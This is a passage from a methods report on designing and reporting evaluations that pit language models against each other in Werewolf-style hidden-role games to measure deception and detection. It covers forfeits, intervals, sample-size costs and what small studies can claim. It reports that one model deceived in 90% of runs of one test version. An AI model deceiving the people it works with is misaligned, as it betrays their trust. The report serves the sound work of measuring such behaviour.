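| Games per model in each role | Letting a large total hide a small number of Werewolf games |
| Table design | Reading the result of a team of copies as one player's skill |
| Role base rates | Crediting a model for playing the easier side |
| Seat assignment, including names and speaking order | Mistaking the advantage of the last word for persuasiveness |
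| Prompts, model versions, reasoning settings and game software | Attributing a change in the set-up to the model |
| Failed and forfeited games for each model, and how they counted | Mistaking formatting errors for bad lying |
| Every model and version that played | Publishing the luckiest of many attempts |
| Intervals on the differences between models | Misjudging a gap from two separate intervals |
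| The probability of each rank | Presenting a near-tie as a settled order |
| Game-level data | Leaving mistakes in the analysis that nobody else can find |

Forfeits can change a result by as much as a real difference in skill. Suppose a model wins half of the games it completes but forfeits one game in ten by answering in the wrong format. Its win rate is 45% if forfeits count as losses and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. The lower figure describes the model's results with this software, and the higher one describes its play when the software can parse its answers. Leaving out forfeits can bias the win rate if the model tends to forfeit in long games or losing positions, so the evaluator should publish both figures. The evaluator should also report results with and without opponents' forfeits, because these give the model wins it didn't earn through play.

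Separate confidence intervals are a poor guide to the difference between two models, because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. If two models play 392 games each and win 50% and 42%, their 95% intervals are about 45% to 55% and 37% to 47%. These intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference is 8 ± 7 percentage points, which excludes zero.

To show how certain the ranks are, the evaluator can redraw the games many times and count how often each model takes each place. Suppose three models win 46%, 43% and 30% of 392 games each. The first would lead in about 80% of the redraws and the second in the other 20%, while the third would almost always come last. These percentages are much more informative than the ranks alone, but 80% is still weak evidence that the first model is better than the second. If two models were equally good, one or the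 other would lead in at least 80% of the redraws in about two tournaments out of five.

A single table with one row per player per game can supply most of these figures. Each row should give the game's number, random seed, prompt, winner and how it ended, along with the player's model version, role, name and speaking position. For 3,136 eight-player games, that is 25,088 rows, which is a small file. The game number lets other analysts resample whole games and notice if someone has counted seats or pairs of opponents instead of games.

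According to Plomecka and colleagues, each Game Arena release includes the raw games, parsed results and confidence intervals. It also specifies the versions of the games, models, prompts, scoring rules and parsers (the programs that read the models' moves). If the software around a model changes, the model enters the ranking as a new submission.

One drawback of publishing full transcripts is that developers can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for Werewolf transcripts, but an evaluator could guard against it by publishing the results table immediately and the transcripts once their prompts are no longer in use. If a claim relies on a particular transcript, the evaluator would still need to publish that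 transcript with the results.

### What existing guidance already requires

Government guidance covers the general items in this standard but not the ones specific to games. The Network wrote its document for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests:

| Topic | The Network's advice | What a hidden-role game adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Define what the test measures before running it | Name the role and the opponents |
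| Sample size | Use power analysis where possible | Count games separately for each role |
| Set-up | Record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and exact code | Record the same details for every opponent |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Put intervals on differences and treat each game as one observation |
| Failures | Read failed transcripts and sort them by cause | State who forfeited and how it counted |
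| Data | Keep full logs | Publish the result of every game |

The Network also describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators would review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing. Its advice on sample size doesn't include a stopping rule or cover role base rates, seats or team make-up.

That is partly because the Network excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It does note that many of its practices apply to agentic evaluations. A Werewolf tournament is mostly an agentic evaluation, and a test of whether models choose to deceive, such as Four Bridges, is both kinds.

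The UK AI Security Institute presents the Network's document as shared international guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces that draft as preliminary, voluntary practices. NIST's latest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of study, on how much AI improves what people can do (SI stands for super intelligence).

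Another NIST document, AI 800-3, is more useful for analyzing a tournament. It recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can treat prompts or opponents as a sample from a larger population. NIST applied them to results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer tests and reports that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. For Werewolf, such a regression could estimate deception and detection strengths separately while allowing for variation between prompts.

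Academic checklists include more items than most evaluators report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) organizes 730 recommendations from 52 papers into a reporting framework that includes preregistration, run logs, data access and the risk that a model has seen the test before. The paper classifies earlier schemes such as BetterBench, STREAM and Eval Factsheets as covering evaluation reporting only partly.

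In a database of more than 100,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting or generation setting. Some of those details may have been lost when contributors converted results to the database's format, so the figure may overstate how often evaluators left details out.

Reuel and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that another checklist would help. Forms that evaluators fill in by hand duplicate work, and few evaluators have adopted them. The proposed standard therefore relies heavily on one table that the game software can write automatically. The evaluator would still have to write the claim, the smallest difference, the number of games and the stopping rule, but these fit on less than a page.

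### A plan for eight models

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare eight models as Werewolves, using single-model teams, and to detect differences of 10 percentage points with 80% power. By the formula for separate games, each model needs 392 games as the Werewolves, or 56 against each of the other seven models' villages. Each pair of models has two match-ups, one with each model as the Werewolves, so the evaluation needs 56 match-ups and 3,136 games in all.

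At about $52 a game, the upper bound from Patel's Clocktower project, the costs would be:

| Smallest detectable difference | Games per match-up | Werewolf games per model | Total games | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 14 | 98 | 784 | $41,000 |
| 10 points | 56 | 392 | 3,136 | $163,000 |
| 10 points, corrected for 28 pairs | 113 | 791 | 6,328 | $329,000 |
| 5 points | 224 | 1,568 | 12,544 | $652,000 |

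The price is a rough estimate, because a game of Werewolf may cost more or less than one of Blood on the Clocktower. Every game also has a village side, so the same 3,136 games would measure detection as precisely as deception.

This schedule slightly favors models with strong villages. No model's wolves play against its own village, so the model with the best village gets the easiest opponents as Werewolves. If wolves typically win 30% of games against A's village and 50% against B's, and A and B are equally good liars, A's average will be about 3 points higher than B's. The evaluator can correct for this with a rating model that separates deception from detection, or by also having each model play itself. With 49 games for each of the 64 possible match-ups, every model still plays 392 games as the Werewolves, the total is still 3,136, and all eight face the same villages. The games between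 copies also show each model's base rate, which is how often its wolves beat its own village.

The 49 games per match-up can be split into seven games under each of seven prompts, which matters if the claim is meant to cover more than one prompt. If the choice of prompt affected results as much as it seemed to in Mini-Mafia, the smallest detectable difference for prompts in general would be about 20 points with one prompt and about 12 points with seven. The plan can detect a 10-point difference only for the prompts actually used.

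The registered claim could then read: "Under these seven prompts, and against villages played by these eight models, some models win at least 10 percentage points more often than others as Werewolves." The evaluator would add that no one will analyze the results until all 3,136 games finish, that forfeits count as losses in the main analysis, and that games interrupted by a server failure will be replayed with the same seating. To name which pairs of models differ, the evaluator needs the corrected plan, which uses about twice as many games.

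### What a small study can claim

Few small teams could pay $163,000 for a tournament, and a standard that required one would stop them from publishing. But many useful claims about deception don't involve ranking models. Twenty games cost at most about $1,000 at Patel's rate, and they can support statements like these:

| Result | A claim the games support | A claim they don't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
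| A model lied in 1 of 20 games | "The model told a deliberate lie in at least one game. The transcript is attached." | "The model lies 5% of the time." |
| It lied in 6 of 20 games | "It lied in 30% of games with this prompt and these opponents (95% interval 15% to 52%)." | "It lies in about a third of its games." |
| It lied in none of 20 games | "We saw no lies. The true rate under these conditions could be as high as 14%." | "The model does not lie." |
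| Two models won 18 and 8 of 20 games each | "The first won more often, by 50 points (95% interval 21 to 70)." | "The first wins 90% of its games as a Werewolf." |
| Two models won 11 and 9 of 20 games each | "We could not tell them apart. The gap could be anywhere from −19 to 37 points." | "The two models are equally good." |

To support the claim in the first row, the transcript should include the lie, the information the model had at the time and, if available, private reasoning that shows why it lied. A false statement alone is not enough, since the model might have made a mistake. The evaluator should also say how many games they searched to find the lie.

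Small studies can also detect very large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, deceived in 90% of runs of one version of Four Bridges and in no runs of the other. If those are the true rates, five runs of each version would have a 92% chance of producing a significant result, but the conclusion would apply only to Sol and those two sets of instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute designed HiBayES, a set of Bayesian methods for evaluations, partly for studies with fewer than about 20 results per model. Methods of this kind estimate all the models together, which pulls extreme results from small samples toward the average. A model that won by luck is then less likely to look exceptional, but the intervals remain wide when each model has played only a few games.

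Several small teams could also share a large tournament. If four teams each ran the 784-game plan with the same models, prompts and software, they would have 3,136 games in total, enough to detect 10-point differences. Organizations rarely run the same test on the same model. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Before pooling games, teams would therefore need to agree on the exact software and rules, and each play a few identical match-ups to check that their results are consistent.

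The Network does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. For hidden-role games, the evaluator could start with those that don't require extra games: writing down the claim in advance, recording the exact models and prompts, counting games by role, and publishing the result of every game, including the failures.
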